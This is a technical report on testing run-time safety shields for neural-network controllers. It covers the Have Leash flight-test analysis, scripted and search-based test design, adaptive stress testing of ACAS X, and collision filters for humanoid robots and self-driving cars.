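*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. In the test, a neural network flies a wingman, an aircraft that must join a piloted lead aircraft in formation. A filtering shield keeps the wingman away from the lead and inside a geofence, the boundary of its permitted airspace. A safety pilot on board can take over at any time. A separate monitor also gives this pilot control if the aircraft exceeds limits on variables such as speed or roll rate, so it acts as a second, switching shield with a human as its fallback.

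Systems Theoretic Process Analysis examines the commands and feedback that pass between the parts of a system, so it can find accidents in which no part breaks, such as those caused by two working components using different units.

The analysis starts from accidents, meaning losses that nobody involved will accept. Have Leash has five: death or injury, damage to property on the ground, damage to an aircraft or its loss, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure to achieve the mission's goals. From these the analysts derived six hazards, which are conditions that can lead to an accident:

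- The aircraft comes too close to another aircraft or to terrain.
- It loses control.
- It leaves its permitted airspace.
- It manoeuvres violently enough to harm the pilot or the airframe.
- It loses the recorded data.
- It does not carry out the planned operations.

Lost data is a hazard alongside collision because a flight without a record has to be repeated, which exposes the pilots to the same risks again.

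The analysts then diagrammed the signals between the ground station, the two aircraft and the wingman's internal parts, and examined how those signals could become unsafe. The table shows how the method's four kinds of unsafe control action apply to a shield.

| Kind | Shield on the wingman | Shield on the braking vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provided in the wrong context | Its avoidance command takes the aircraft out of its airspace | It brakes fully on an empty road with a lorry close behind |
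| Not provided | It sends no correction while the wingman closes on the lead | It lets the controller drive on past the trigger distance |
| Wrong timing | Its correction arrives late because the calculation overran | It applies the brakes one cycle late |
| Wrong duration | It stops correcting while the aircraft still points at the lead | It releases the brakes after half a second and the controller accelerates |

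The published tables for the wingman's shield cover unsafe, late and missing commands but not duration, so the wingman example in the last row was added for this report. Testers should also add a duration entry for their own systems, because a shield that starts braking on time but releases too soon would pass any test that ended when the override began.

For each unsafe control action, the analysts looked for causal scenarios, or ways it could happen. The shield's command could be late because the shield's clock has drifted from the receiving component's. It could be missing because a connection has failed, because no safe command exists, or because someone switched the shield off and then back on when the aircraft was already too close to the lead. Before the detailed analysis began, interviews with people involved in the project had also produced 14 common cause scenarios, including icing,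 a distracted pilot, flight through the lead's jet wash (the disturbed air behind it) and the loss of satellite positioning. Hobbs and colleagues link the loss of positioning to three hazards: lost separation, departure from the airspace and failure to carry out the plan.

### From a cause to a test case

One line of the analysis runs as follows, with a test case added at the end:

1. **Accident:** an aircraft suffers damage or destruction.
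2. **Hazard:** the wingman comes too close to the lead.
3. **Unsafe control action:** the lead sends no position report while the wingman is near it.
4. **Causal scenario:** a system error or a data dropout stops the reports.
5. **Requirement:** the wingman alerts the pilot and follows a contingency plan, such as loitering or returning to base.
6. **Test case:** a simulated lead flies straight and level, a scripted controller steers the wingman towards it, and the reports stop one cycle before the shield would have intervened.

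The analysis does not give the timing in the last step, which determines whether the test is worth running. Suppose the braking vehicle holds 10 m/s and its distance sensor freezes for half a second, during which the shield keeps using the last reading. If the sensor freezes 30 metres from the wall, the readings return at 25 metres, before the shield needs to brake. If it freezes at 13.5 metres, just outside the shield's trigger distance of 12.86, the shield keeps reading 13.5 while the vehicle travels to 8.5 metres. The shield then brakes too late, and the vehicle hits the wall at 5 m/s. A tester who injected this fault at random moments in a long drive would mostly see harmless cases.

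Some of the requirements in the analysis suggest tests. If the network stops sending commands, the shield should work from the last one it received. A good test is to cut off the network's output right after it commands a turn towards the geofence. The analysts also state that the shield does not account for jet wash. A tester can arrange the aircraft so that the shield's easiest way around the lead passes behind it, with the safety pilot ready to intervene. If the wingman then enters the jet wash, the test has found a gap in the protection even though the shield met its specification.

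### Test objectives and the build-up to live aircraft

Hobbs and colleagues set five objectives for the flight test. In each case the team would also compare the flight data with the simulation.

1. Evaluate the shield's collision avoidance.
2. Evaluate its geofence.
3. Evaluate both at the same time.
4. Evaluate a network that trained without the shield as it joins the formation.
5. Evaluate a network that trained with the shield on the same task.

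The third objective is needed because a shield that can satisfy each constraint alone may still fail when both apply. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) designed a filter for this combination and tested it in simulation. Their safety guarantee does not account for limits on how hard an aircraft can turn or accelerate, but they tuned the controllers to keep commands within reasonable bounds in the simulated runs. Testers of such a filter should look for the scenario that requires the hardest maneuvers, such as another aircraft approaching from the only side that the geofence leaves open.

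Early tests can use a simulated lead aircraft, either a computer simulation or a ground simulator with a person at the controls, before moving to a live one. The wingman is still a real aircraft but receives substitute position signals, which saves the cost of a second aircraft and removes the risk of hitting it. However, a simulated lead leaves no jet wash, and the safety pilot cannot see it. The pilot's view through the window is one of the safeguards in the analysis because it gives an independent check on the instruments. Collision tests with a simulated lead can therefore show how the shield responds to position data, but they do not test that safeguard.

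### Scripted controllers

The plan for Have Leash includes testing the shield with a scripted controller as well as with the network. A script can be as simple as full acceleration towards the wall, and it lets the tester choose the exact state in which the dangerous command arrives. The tester can then repeat the run with the same command after changing the shield. If the shield fails in a scripted test, unusual behavior by the network can't be the cause.

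Testers should script more than full acceleration. A controller that alternates between accelerating and braking can expose chatter, and one that waits for the shield to hand back control before accelerating again tests whether the shield is ready to act again. A script can also copy a known weakness. A formal analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network found that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance (Cofer, 2023). A tester could script this failure at several closing speeds.

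Human pilots can also fly scripted scenarios. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) had a pilot try to breach the limits that a shield enforced on a modified F-16. In one test, the pilot flew at a geofence with the nose about five degrees down, to reach it and the altitude floor at the same time. In another, the pilot turned away, regained control from the shield, then rolled back and flew at the boundary again.

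A script does not reproduce the learned controller's reaction to the shield. A network may respond to an override by commanding even more acceleration, or it may have learned in training to rely on the shield. The network's computation time also varies, whereas a script responds almost instantly. Finally, a script contains only the errors its author thought of, which is a serious limitation when the shield was fitted because nobody could foresee what the network would do.

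### Deliberately badly trained networks

Collins Aerospace triggered its taxiing shield with networks it had deliberately trained badly. Cofer reports that one network was trained only on morning images and then guided the aircraft at four in the afternoon. Another was trained on afternoon images and tested at noon. The shield intervened in both cases. In the noon test, it slowed or halted the aircraft because of the predicted distance from the centreline.

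This produces errors that an engineer would struggle to write by hand. In low sun, for example, a network may drift gradually to one side, recover for a moment and drift again, as a deployed network might. Low sun could also cause errors in the shield's vision monitor, and a steering command scripted at noon would not reveal that common cause. To test the vision monitor, though, a tester would also have to withhold the satellite signal, because the shield uses that signal instead of vision when it is available.

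A tester who uses a bad network to trigger the shield has little control over where the errors occur. The network may steer badly in the middle of a wide runway but perfectly at the narrow turn where the shield has the least room. It may also be so bad that the shield stops the aircraft within seconds, so a hundred runs may all test the same early intervention. A shield that handles a network with one known defect may still fail with a better network whose defect is unknown. Bad networks seem most useful after scripted tests have covered the boundary states, because they can produce errors that the scripts left out.

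### Hostile surroundings

A shield may also fail because the obstacle is moving. The braking vehicle's trigger distances are calculated for a fixed wall, but the obstacle could be another vehicle reversing towards it at 1 m/s. If the braking vehicle is just outside the trigger distance at 10 m/s and its controller is accelerating, it needs about 2.3 seconds to stop. The obstacle moves 2.3 metres in that time, and the two collide even though the shield has followed its rule exactly. Tests against a stationary wall cannot expose this error, whichever scripted controller they use.

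Pranger and Könighofer tested a shield in a small grid world where an adversary tries to catch the learner. With the allowed risk set to zero, the shielded learner soon reached its goal and kept avoiding the adversary. This is a good test of whether the shield can deal with an opponent, but the shield was built from a model of that same environment, so it already accounted for the adversary's available moves. A tester also needs an opponent that moves faster than the model allows, to find out how the shield behaves when the model's assumption about speed is wrong.

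Scenarios need limits on how hostile other agents can be, because no shield can keep the system safe in every situation. If a pedestrian steps out 3 metres in front of a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s, the run can only test whether the shield reduced the impact speed. Before recording a failure to prevent the collision, the tester has to check that the system was still recoverable when the shield could first have detected the danger. Have Leash avoids this problem by excluding hostile behaviour altogether. The lead flies planned manoeuvres with limited deviations, and the wingman is responsible for keeping clear. That is sensible for a first flight with people on board, but the results would not apply to a sudden turn by the lead towards its wingman, which should be scripted and tested in simulation.

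### Finding boundary states by search

For the braking vehicle, a formula gives the states in which a wrong command matters, but many systems have no such formula. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) finds these states by trial. The tested agents had learned to play Super Mario Bros. and had no shield, but the method carries over with a few changes.

The method begins with a depth-first search, which follows one sequence of actions as far as it can before trying another. When the sequence ends in an unsafe state, such as the loss of a life, the search backtracks to the last state with an untried action and tries that action. The search stops when it reaches the goal, and the successful sequence becomes the reference trace. Any state on this trace where the search tried another branch and had to backtrack becomes a boundary state.

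In the braking example, suppose the vehicle starts 20 metres from the wall at 10 m/s. For simplicity, commands take effect at once and the search can only hold speed or brake fully, trying to hold speed first. It holds speed until the vehicle hits the wall, then backtracks and tries braking earlier and earlier. Every attempt fails until the vehicle brakes 10 metres from the wall, which stops it just at the wall without a collision. The reference trace is therefore ten cycles at constant speed followed by twenty cycles of braking.

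The state at 10 metres is a boundary state, because holding speed for one more cycle makes a collision certain. The state at the start of each of the next nineteen cycles is also a boundary state, because releasing the brakes for even one of those cycles would also cause a crash. A tester who starts runs from these later states can check whether the shield hands back control too soon, the duration error missing from the Have Leash tables.

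Tappler and colleagues define a bad state as one that is certain to lead to an unsafe state, whatever the agent does. A boundary state is not itself bad but has a bad state among its possible successors. When outcomes depend partly on chance, a state can be neither bad nor recoverable. For example, a state with a 99% chance of reaching an unsafe state under every policy does not count as bad, so a shield tester may want to exclude states from which only luck can save the system.

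### Three test suites and the number of repetitions

The simple suite replays the reference trace up to each boundary state and then lets the agent act for a fixed number of steps. A test fails if the agent reaches an unsafe state within those steps. In the published experiments, the agents acted for 40 steps and each test ran ten times. An agent with only two moves, running and jumping to the right, failed about 10% of these tests, while the agent with the largest choice of moves failed about 38%.

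The interval suite also starts a chosen number of steps before and after each boundary state, always on the reference trace. It found failures that the simple suite had missed near two of the early boundary states. The action-coverage suite goes back k steps from each boundary state and tries every sequence of k actions from there before the agent takes over. With A possible actions, this makes A^k tests per boundary state. A vehicle that can accelerate, hold speed or brake needs 9 tests for k = 2 and 243 for k = 5, so k has to stay small.

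In a random environment, one attempt at an action may not show everything that can happen. If an outcome has probability p, the number of attempts needed to see it at least once with confidence c is

n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p).

For p = 0.1 and c = 0.9 this gives 21.9, so the search tries each action 22 times in each state. A one-in-a-thousand outcome would need 2,302 attempts. The formula also requires the tester to know the smallest relevant probability beforehand.

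The formula covers one outcome at a time, so Tappler and colleagues claim too much when they write that this number of attempts ensures that the search observes all possible states with the chosen confidence. If an action has ten equally likely outcomes, the chance of seeing all ten in 22 attempts is only about 30%, and raising it to 90% takes about 44 attempts. The confidence falls further over a long search with many actions. The formula still gives a useful minimum, as long as readers don't take 90% to be the chance that the search has found every danger.

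In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) later used failed boundary tests to repair agents by retraining each one on examples of safe behaviour near the failures. This corrected most of the unsafe behaviour they had detected. An engineer who adjusts a shield after a failed test should rerun the suite and add new starting states, because the adjustment may work only for the old ones.

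### Adapting the suites to a shield

The search for boundary states has to run with the shield off, because a working shield would keep the vehicle away from the wall and the search would have no crashes to backtrack from. During the tests, the shield is on and a scripted controller replaces the learned agent. A test passes if the shield responds as specified and the vehicle stays safe until it stops. Stopping from 15 m/s takes up to 3.3 seconds, or 33 control cycles.

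The search finds the recovery limit, the last point at which braking can still prevent a crash, but the trigger lies farther from the wall. The tester should therefore place starting states at offsets around both points. The distance between them is the shield's reserve, and comparing the measured reserve with the calculated value gives an early check on the model used to set the trigger.

Tappler and colleagues do not start tests in bad states, where the agent is bound to lose, because the result would not show how skilled it is. Such states are worth including when testing a shield in simulation, to check whether it responds as specified when the system can no longer recover.

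The action combinations should span at least the shield's delay, which is two cycles for the braking vehicle. They can expose a shield whose speed estimate lags when the vehicle has just accelerated. All combinations are also worth trying in the first cycles after a hand-back, when a badly written timer might prevent the shield from acting again.

### A test matrix for the braking vehicle

The braking formula gives trigger distances of 3.96, 12.86 and 26.76 metres at 5, 10 and 15 m/s. The matrix below has four cases for each speed, and each entry gives the distance from the wall at the first check and then the correct outcome. In the first three cases, the scripted controller accelerates at 2 m/s² throughout, and the brakes take effect 0.1 s after the check that triggers the override. In the last case, the controller is already braking at a steady 4 m/s² to stop 2 metres from the wall.

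| Case | 5 m/s | 10 m/s | 15 m/s | Correct response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just outside the trigger | 4.06 m; stops at 0.10 m | 12.96 m; stops at 0.10 m | 26.86 m; stops at 0.10 m | Pass the first command, override at the next check |
| Just inside the trigger | 3.86 m; stops at 0.65 m | 12.76 m; stops at 1.35 m | 26.66 m; stops at 2.05 m | Override at the first check |
| Beyond recovery | 3.00 m; hits at 1.5 m/s | 11.00 m; hits at 2.0 m/s | 24.00 m; hits at 2.5 m/s | Override at the first check with full braking |
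| Controlled stop | 5.13 m; stops at 2.00 m | 14.50 m; stops at 2.00 m | 30.13 m; stops at 2.00 m | Never override |

The vehicle ends up closest to the wall when it starts just outside the trigger, even though it starts farther away, because the shield correctly lets one more command through and braking begins a cycle later. A tester who examined only states inside the trigger would miss this case, which leaves the least room for a weak brake or an extra delay.

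The cases just inside the correct trigger distance expose the faulty 12-metre trigger, which ignores acceleration during the delay. At 10 m/s, a shield with this trigger lets the command through at 12.76 metres, and the vehicle hits the wall at about 1 m/s. If the script had held speed constant instead, the vehicle would have stopped 0.76 metres short of the wall, and a tester who checked only for collisions would have accepted the faulty shield.

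Testing at several speeds exposes a shield whose trigger distance is hard-coded at 12.86 metres. Such a shield responds correctly in all three accelerating cases at 10 m/s. But at 15 m/s, starting from 26.66 metres, it lets the vehicle accelerate until it is far too late to stop, and the vehicle hits the wall at more than 13 m/s. The controlled stops expose unnecessary overrides. In these tests, the vehicle always stays at least 1.16 metres outside the correct trigger distance, so any override breaks the specification.

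*Towards Safe World Models* recommends that evaluations report latency, false alarms, margins, task success and recovery success. Here, latency is the time from the first check inside the trigger until the brakes take effect, and the margin is the final distance from the wall. An override during a controlled stop is a false alarm. Task success means stopping at the intended 2 metres. Recovery success means stopping before the wall after an override, which is possible only in the first two rows.

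With fixed delays, each of the twelve cases needs only one simulator run. If the braking delay varies at random and one cycle in ten is slow, running each case 22 times takes 264 runs. The column for 15 m/s assumes a distance sensor with a range of at least 31 metres. If the range is only 25 metres, which limits the vehicle to 14 m/s, the tester should replace the column with a scenario in which the controller commands a higher speed and the shield has to prevent it.

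## Searching for scenarios in which the shield fails

The test matrix for the braking vehicle needs only twelve cases because a formula gives the trigger distance. Once the obstacle can move, the sensor can freeze, and the controller can change its command in every cycle, nobody can pick out the dangerous combinations by hand. With three commands to choose from in each cycle, a 3.3-second run of 33 cycles already has more than five quadrillion possible command sequences. Testers therefore use falsification, an automated search for a scenario that violates a stated safety requirement.

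Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that falsification can handle much larger systems than formal proof can, because it doesn't try to cover every case. For the same reason, a search that finds no failure generally doesn't prove that there are none.

### Turning a requirement into a score

Falsification treats the simulator as a function and searches for inputs that minimise its output. The inputs are scenario parameters, such as the starting speed, the speed of an obstacle or the moment a sensor freezes. The output is a score that is positive if the run met the requirement, falls towards zero as the run comes closer to violating it, and is negative if the run violated it. An optimisation program uses the scores so far to choose the next parameters, and stops when a score is negative or the computing budget runs out.

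Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, compute such scores by turning each condition into a number. If a walking robot must keep its centre of mass above a certain height, the number is the centre of mass's height minus that limit. When two conditions must both hold, the score is the smaller of their numbers, and when either is enough, it is the larger. The score for the whole run is the lowest score at any moment.

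The smaller-of-two rule compares numbers in different units, which can skew the search. If the braking vehicle must stay off the wall and below 16 m/s, a run at 15.5 m/s that stays 3 metres from the wall scores 0.5 for speed and 3 for distance, so the search may use all its runs looking for speeding. Dividing each number by a typical value for that quantity reduces the problem.

### Scoring the shield instead of the controller

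A search aimed at the learned controller mostly finds the controller's weaknesses, which can reveal little about a shield. Xiong and colleagues searched for small disturbances that made learned controllers fail, then used the results to train a shield, with a classifier as its monitor and another learned controller as its fallback. For a simulated humanoid, the shield prevented 91.9% of the failures found against the unshielded controller, but running the search against the shielded system found only 22.9% fewer unsafe states than before. For a simulated F-16 the two figures were 96.4% and 96.7%, so the gap isn't inevitable. Still, a tester who only replays the controller's old failures could badly overrate a shield.

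Testing the shield also requires a different score from testing the learned controller. The closest distance to the wall is a reasonable score for the controller but a misleading one for the shield. A controller that creeps up to the wall and parks 10 centimetres away gets the same score as one that accelerates until the shield stops it 10 centimetres short, even though only the second run tests the shield.

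A two-stage score works better for late or missing interventions. A run that never meets the trigger condition gets its smallest trigger margin plus a large constant, so it always ranks behind a run that does. A run that meets the condition gets its reserve, d − v²/(2b), at the moment the brakes take effect, or its lowest reserve if they never do. The search therefore moves first towards runs that meet the trigger condition, then towards those with the least reserve. In the test matrix, the vehicle that starts 12.96 metres from the wall at 10 m/s has a reserve of 0.10 metres, which falls to −1.37 metres if the shield responds one cycle late.

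Needless interventions require a separate search, because a large safety margin suggests that the override was unnecessary. Among runs with an override, this search selects those in which the vehicle stays farthest from danger when the scenario is repeated with the shield off. A search for inadequate fallbacks can score runs by comparing the measured deceleration with the 5 m/s² that the trigger assumes.

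### Random sampling and the cross-entropy method

Random sampling draws each scenario independently of earlier results. It is a useful baseline but is poor at finding rare failures. If the draws match real operating conditions, the share of runs that fail also estimates the failure rate in operation.

In the frozen-sensor example, the vehicle drives 1,000 metres towards the wall at a constant 10 m/s, and the distance sensor freezes for half a second at a random point. If the shield latches, the vehicle hits the wall only when the last good reading is between 12.86 and 16 metres. The shield has already triggered if the reading is lower, and the vehicle can still stop after the readings return if it is higher. The dangerous stretch covers 3.14 of the 1,000 metres, so a tester needs about 730 random runs for a 90% chance of at least one crash.

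A guided search that scored runs only by their final distance from the wall would do no better here. Whenever the freeze begins beyond 17.86 metres, the vehicle stops normally, between 0.86 and 1.86 metres short of the wall, and nearly all runs look alike. The search has a gradient to follow if the score also includes the distance between the vehicle and its trigger point when the freeze begins.

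The cross-entropy method can then follow that slope. It works in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of scenarios from a bell curve for each parameter.
2. Simulate them and keep a fixed fraction with the best scores, the elite.
3. Fit new bell curves to the elite and draw the next batch from those.

In the frozen-sensor example, with 50 runs per batch and an elite of five, the first elite will typically lie within about 100 metres of the wall, and the second within about ten metres of the trigger. The third batch should then hit the dangerous stretch several times, so the search should need no more than 150 runs.

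The same narrowing can make the method miss failures. If a shield fails in two distant parts of the parameter range, the bell curves may shrink around the failure found first and never reach the other. Running several searches from different starting points, along with some purely random runs, reduces this risk.

Xiong and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and next tries the point with the greatest expected improvement. It needs few runs, so it suits slow simulators. With 40 runs around each state of a flight, 2.6% of the F-16 runs were unsafe, compared with 0.01% for random disturbances. The method works poorly with many parameters, however, and for the humanoid the team had to restrict the search to the nine variables that seemed to matter most.

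### Adaptive stress testing

These methods look for the worst violation, which may hardly ever happen. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely sequence of events that leads to a failure. It needs a probability for every random event in the simulator, such as a gust of wind, a lost reading or another driver's turn.

Suppose that each distance reading has a 1% chance of dropping out, that the brakes respond one cycle late in 10% of runs, and that the vehicle's checks at 10 m/s fall at 13.5 metres, 12.5 metres and so on. Several combinations end in a crash:

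| Events | Approximate probability | Impact speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four readings in a row drop out | 1 in 100 million | 5 m/s |
| Two readings in a row drop out | 1 in 10,000 | 2.2 m/s |
| One reading drops out and the brakes respond late | 1 in 1,000 | 2.2 m/s |

A search for the hardest impact would return the scenario with four lost readings. Adaptive stress testing would return the one with a single lost reading and late brakes, which engineers should probably fix first.

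The method treats the search as a game for a reinforcement learner, which chooses the random events at each time step. Lee and colleagues give it three kinds of reward:

- At each step before the end, it receives log p, the logarithm of the probability of the events it chose.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a large bonus.
- If the run ends safely, it loses the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failing.

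Probabilities along a path multiply, so their logarithms add up, and the failure with the highest total is the most likely one. The miss distance guides the search until it finds a failure. After that, severity doesn't affect the ranking, so a likely scrape ranks above an unlikely fatal crash. Testers who care about severity can define a failure as an impact above a certain speed.

The result also depends on the probabilities. Lee and colleagues assume that events at different steps are independent, and the table is based on the same assumption. But a loose connector could easily lose four readings in a row, and the real chance would then be far greater than 1 in 100 million.

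### The stress tests of ACAS X

The best-documented early use of the method was on ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace the existing system, TCAS. When another aircraft comes too close, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, both systems instruct the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate. They don't take over the controls, so the pilot's response is part of the fallback.

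Lee and colleagues tested prototypes in simulation. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The search controlled only what the pilots did when they had no instruction to follow. The sensors had no noise, and every pilot obeyed the first instruction after exactly five seconds and later ones after exactly three.

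The prototype arrived as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, which the search could neither read nor restore. It therefore controlled the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, because the same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same flight. A tree search tried new seeds at each step but returned more often to those that had led to high rewards. To keep it from settling too early, the search chose the seed with the highest value of

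Q + c√(ln N / n),

where Q is the average reward after that seed, N the number of visits to the current state, n the number of times the search had tried the seed there, and c a constant. The square root is large for seeds that the search has rarely tried.

The team's search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters among three. Random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. The encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near collision, and the search then chose the pilots' manoeuvres to make one more likely, so 18% and 25% are not failure rates for ACAS X.

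Many of the failures came from timing. In one encounter, an aircraft received an instruction to climb, but during the pilot's five-second delay it crossed below the other aircraft. It then climbed towards the other aircraft, and the system reversed the instruction too late. Another failure exposed a problem with the design of ACAS X, which coordinates aircraft in pairs. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they pass above and below. The search found encounters in which all three aircraft received conflicting messages, so none of them moved out of the way. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it, but the search found it without help, which gives some confidence in the method.

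Lee and colleagues gave their results to the development team. In September 2018, the aviation standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS. By then, researchers had also applied adaptive stress testing to autonomous cars.

### Comparing two systems

A replacement shield can be safer overall than the old one and still fail where the old one would have worked. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues searched for such cases in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*. They ran two simulators side by side with the same seeds, one with ACAS X and the other with TCAS. The score rewarded a near collision with ACAS X and penalised one with TCAS. If neither simulator produced a near collision, the score favoured a small miss distance with ACAS X and a large one with TCAS.

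The team searched 2,700 encounters, at three hours of computing each, and kept the ten best paths from each search. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 contained a near collision under ACAS X but not under TCAS. When the team searched instead for near collisions that occurred only under TCAS, it found 39. These counts exaggerate the evidence because several paths often came from one encounter. The 28 cases came from 10 encounters and the 39 from 22.

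ACAS X alerts later than TCAS, which reduces unnecessary alerts, but the cases show that the later alert left too little time in some encounters with fast climbs or descents. An overall accident rate would not have revealed this tradeoff.

The developers also knew that ACAS X could fail when a pilot accelerated hard against an instruction before obeying it. Lee and colleagues penalized such runs to steer the search toward other failures. Testers can do the same when a search keeps returning a known fault, as long as they record the penalty and remove it once the fault is fixed.

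Shield testers could use the same arrangement with the shield on in one simulator and off in the other. If a scenario ended in a crash only with the shield on, the shield would have caused the crash, for example by making the vehicle stop fully in front of a lorry. Comparing an old and a new version of the shield would reveal failures that an update introduced.

### Seven collision filters for humanoid robots

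In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for failures in seven filtering shields meant to keep a humanoid robot from hitting obstacles. Each shield limits a safety index φ, which rises with danger, whereas the barrier function h in the braking example falls. When φ is too high, the filter must lower it at least as fast as a set speed, called the escape rate.

The Safe Set Algorithm requires φ to fall at a constant rate once it is above zero, while the Sublevel Safe Set algorithm requires a rate proportional to φ. The control barrier function applies the proportional rule even while the robot is safe, as in the braking example. The other four filters are variants that relax the requirement when no command can meet it.

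In its simplest form with motion included, the index is

φ = d_min − d − k·ḋ,

where d is the gap to the obstacle, d_min the required gap, ḋ the speed at which the gap is growing and k a constant. To bring φ down at an escape rate D, the filter needs ḋ + k·d̈ ≥ D, where d̈ is the acceleration away from the obstacle. Enough acceleration satisfies this even while the gap is still shrinking. An arm can therefore hit the obstacle although the filter has met its constraint in every cycle, because the escape rate was too low for the arm's current motion.

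For example, an obstacle comes into view 10 centimetres from an arm that is moving towards it at w = 1 m/s, with k = 0.2 seconds. The proposed command keeps pushing the arm forward, so the filter enforces exactly the required rate. Solving the equation gives the smallest gap as

d + kD·ln(1 + w/D) − kw.

With an escape rate of 0.1 m/s, the result is −5 centimetres, which means the arm hits the obstacle. At 1 m/s, the arm turns back 3.9 centimetres short of it.

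But the higher rate needs an initial acceleration of (w + D)/k = 10 m/s². If the motors can deliver only 8, no allowed command satisfies the constraint. The escape rate is now too high for the available control. Bao and colleagues measure this with the feasibility margin

γ = C − D − L.

C is the fastest rate at which any allowed command can push φ down, and L is the rate at which φ would rise without any command. If γ is negative, the filter has no solution. For the arm, C is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 and L equals the closing speed of 1, so γ = 0.6 − D. The filter works only with an escape rate between about 0.4 and 0.6 m/s, because the arm hits the obstacle at lower rates and the filter has no solution at higher ones.

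If the motors can deliver only 6 m/s², then γ = 0.2 − D and no escape rate works, even though full braking would stop the arm within 8.3 centimetres. A crash from this state would clearly be the filter's fault. A barrier function of the form used for the braking vehicle would avoid this failure, because full braking always satisfies its constraint inside the recoverable set. Bao and colleagues conclude that an adversary can always drive a filter that uses only the current state into a state with no solution. That seems too strong, because their evidence concerns these indices and settings, and they also say that many scenarios contain no such failure.

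The proposed command does not appear in γ. It affects which allowed command the filter chooses, but whether any allowed command exists depends only on the robot's state, its surroundings, the escape rate and the limits of its motors. Holding the robot in one state and feeding the filter ever more dangerous commands will therefore never expose a case where no command is allowed. The search has to vary the robot's state on arrival, including its posture and speed.

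The lowest γ in a run would make a good score, since a simulator can calculate γ in every cycle and γ can turn negative before any contact. But it would miss some failures. With an escape rate of 0.1 m/s and the stronger motors, γ is 0.5, well above zero, and the arm still hits the obstacle. Two obstacles can also require incompatible movements even when γ is positive for each alone. The relaxed filters always return a command, so testers should also record how far each filter relaxed its constraint.

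Bao and colleagues saw the narrow range of workable escape rates in a simulated reaching task with the Safe Set Algorithm. Raising the rate first removed a collision, but at higher rates the failure returned because the filter had no solution. As the arm moved, the part nearest the obstacle switched between places such as the wrist and the elbow. The motors could not move these parts away equally fast, so one fixed rate had to suit quite different situations.

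The comparison of search methods used scenarios in which it was already known that the filter could fail. Each method got 125 simulated trials per scenario, and each trial started a normally safe task from a different state. A failure was either a collision or a deadlock in which the robot never finished the task.

| Search method | Failures found | Share of trials | Scenarios with a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
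| Random | 1,760 | 35.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Random, starting near obstacles | 1,751 | 35.0% | 40 of 40 |
| Cross-entropy | 3,277 | 65.5% | 40 of 40 |
| Cross-entropy, starting near obstacles | 3,006 | 60.1% | 38 of 40 |

The paper's text describes 35 scenarios, five for each filter, while its table lists 40. The percentages fit 40 scenarios, or 5,000 trials per method. The abstract reports three times as many failures as the baseline, but the counts give 1.86 times as many.

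Random sampling found at least one failure in every scenario, so it works as well as the cross-entropy method if the goal is only to learn whether a filter can fail in a given scenario. The cross-entropy method found more failures, but many may be near-copies because it concentrates on regions where it has already found failures. When it started near obstacles, it found no failures in two scenarios. Random sampling also gave no evidence that failures cluster around obstacles.

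These percentages don't measure how often the filters would fail in use. Bao and colleagues selected the scenarios to expose weaknesses in the filters, and they say they don't know how common such failures are. The simulations also left out perception errors. However, selected cases recurred on a real humanoid, so the failures are not just products of the simulator.

### Crashes that no shield could prevent

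A search that can choose the starting distance may start the braking vehicle one metre from the wall at 15 m/s, where a collision is as unavoidable as with the pedestrian who steps out 3 metres ahead.

Realistic simulators produce less obvious cases of the same problem. In one ACAS X encounter, one aircraft had to avoid a second below it and a third descending from above, and Lee and colleagues could not tell whether any instruction would have kept all three apart. In another, the aircraft started in positions they might never have reached in normal flight. Xiong and colleagues note that some disturbed robots had so much forward momentum that they would have fallen whatever the shield did.

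A tester can check whether a crash was avoidable by returning the simulator to the first moment at which the shield could have detected the danger, then searching for a sequence of allowed commands that avoids the crash. Finding one shows that the crash was avoidable. If the search finds none, the crash may still have been avoidable, unless a formula or a proof shows that the state was beyond recovery. Checking every crash takes a lot of computation, so some recent scenario generators are designed to avoid producing unsurvivable scenarios.

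### Restricting the search to survivable scenarios

*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests self-driving cars by generating scenarios with one hostile car. It uses a model trained on recorded traffic to predict how other cars move. At each step, the model ranks 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning for the hostile car, and SaFeR keeps the 20 most likely. From these, it picks the one that brings the hostile car closest to the tested car while still leaving the tested car a way to avoid a collision. If none of the 20 leaves a way out, SaFeR picks the one that comes nearest to doing so.

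A neural network estimates the largest feasible region, which is the set of states from which ideal driving could still keep the vehicle safe. The recoverable set is defined the same way, but with a particular fallback instead of ideal driving. The network was trained on 300,000 simulated interactions, so the boundary it estimates is not guaranteed to be correct.

Cui and colleagues measured the effect on 1,000 recorded traffic scenes. They first measured how often the hostile car caused a collision when the tested car followed its recorded path without reacting. Then they let a driving program react and counted how often it avoided harm. Without the feasibility restriction, the collision rate was 82.7% and the program came through 52.7% of the scenarios safely. With the restriction, the collision rate fell modestly to 76.1%, while the program's success rate rose to 86.5%. The restriction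 therefore removed many scenarios that the program could not survive. The remaining 13.5% are ambiguous, because the program may have driven badly or the network's assessment of the scenario may have been wrong.

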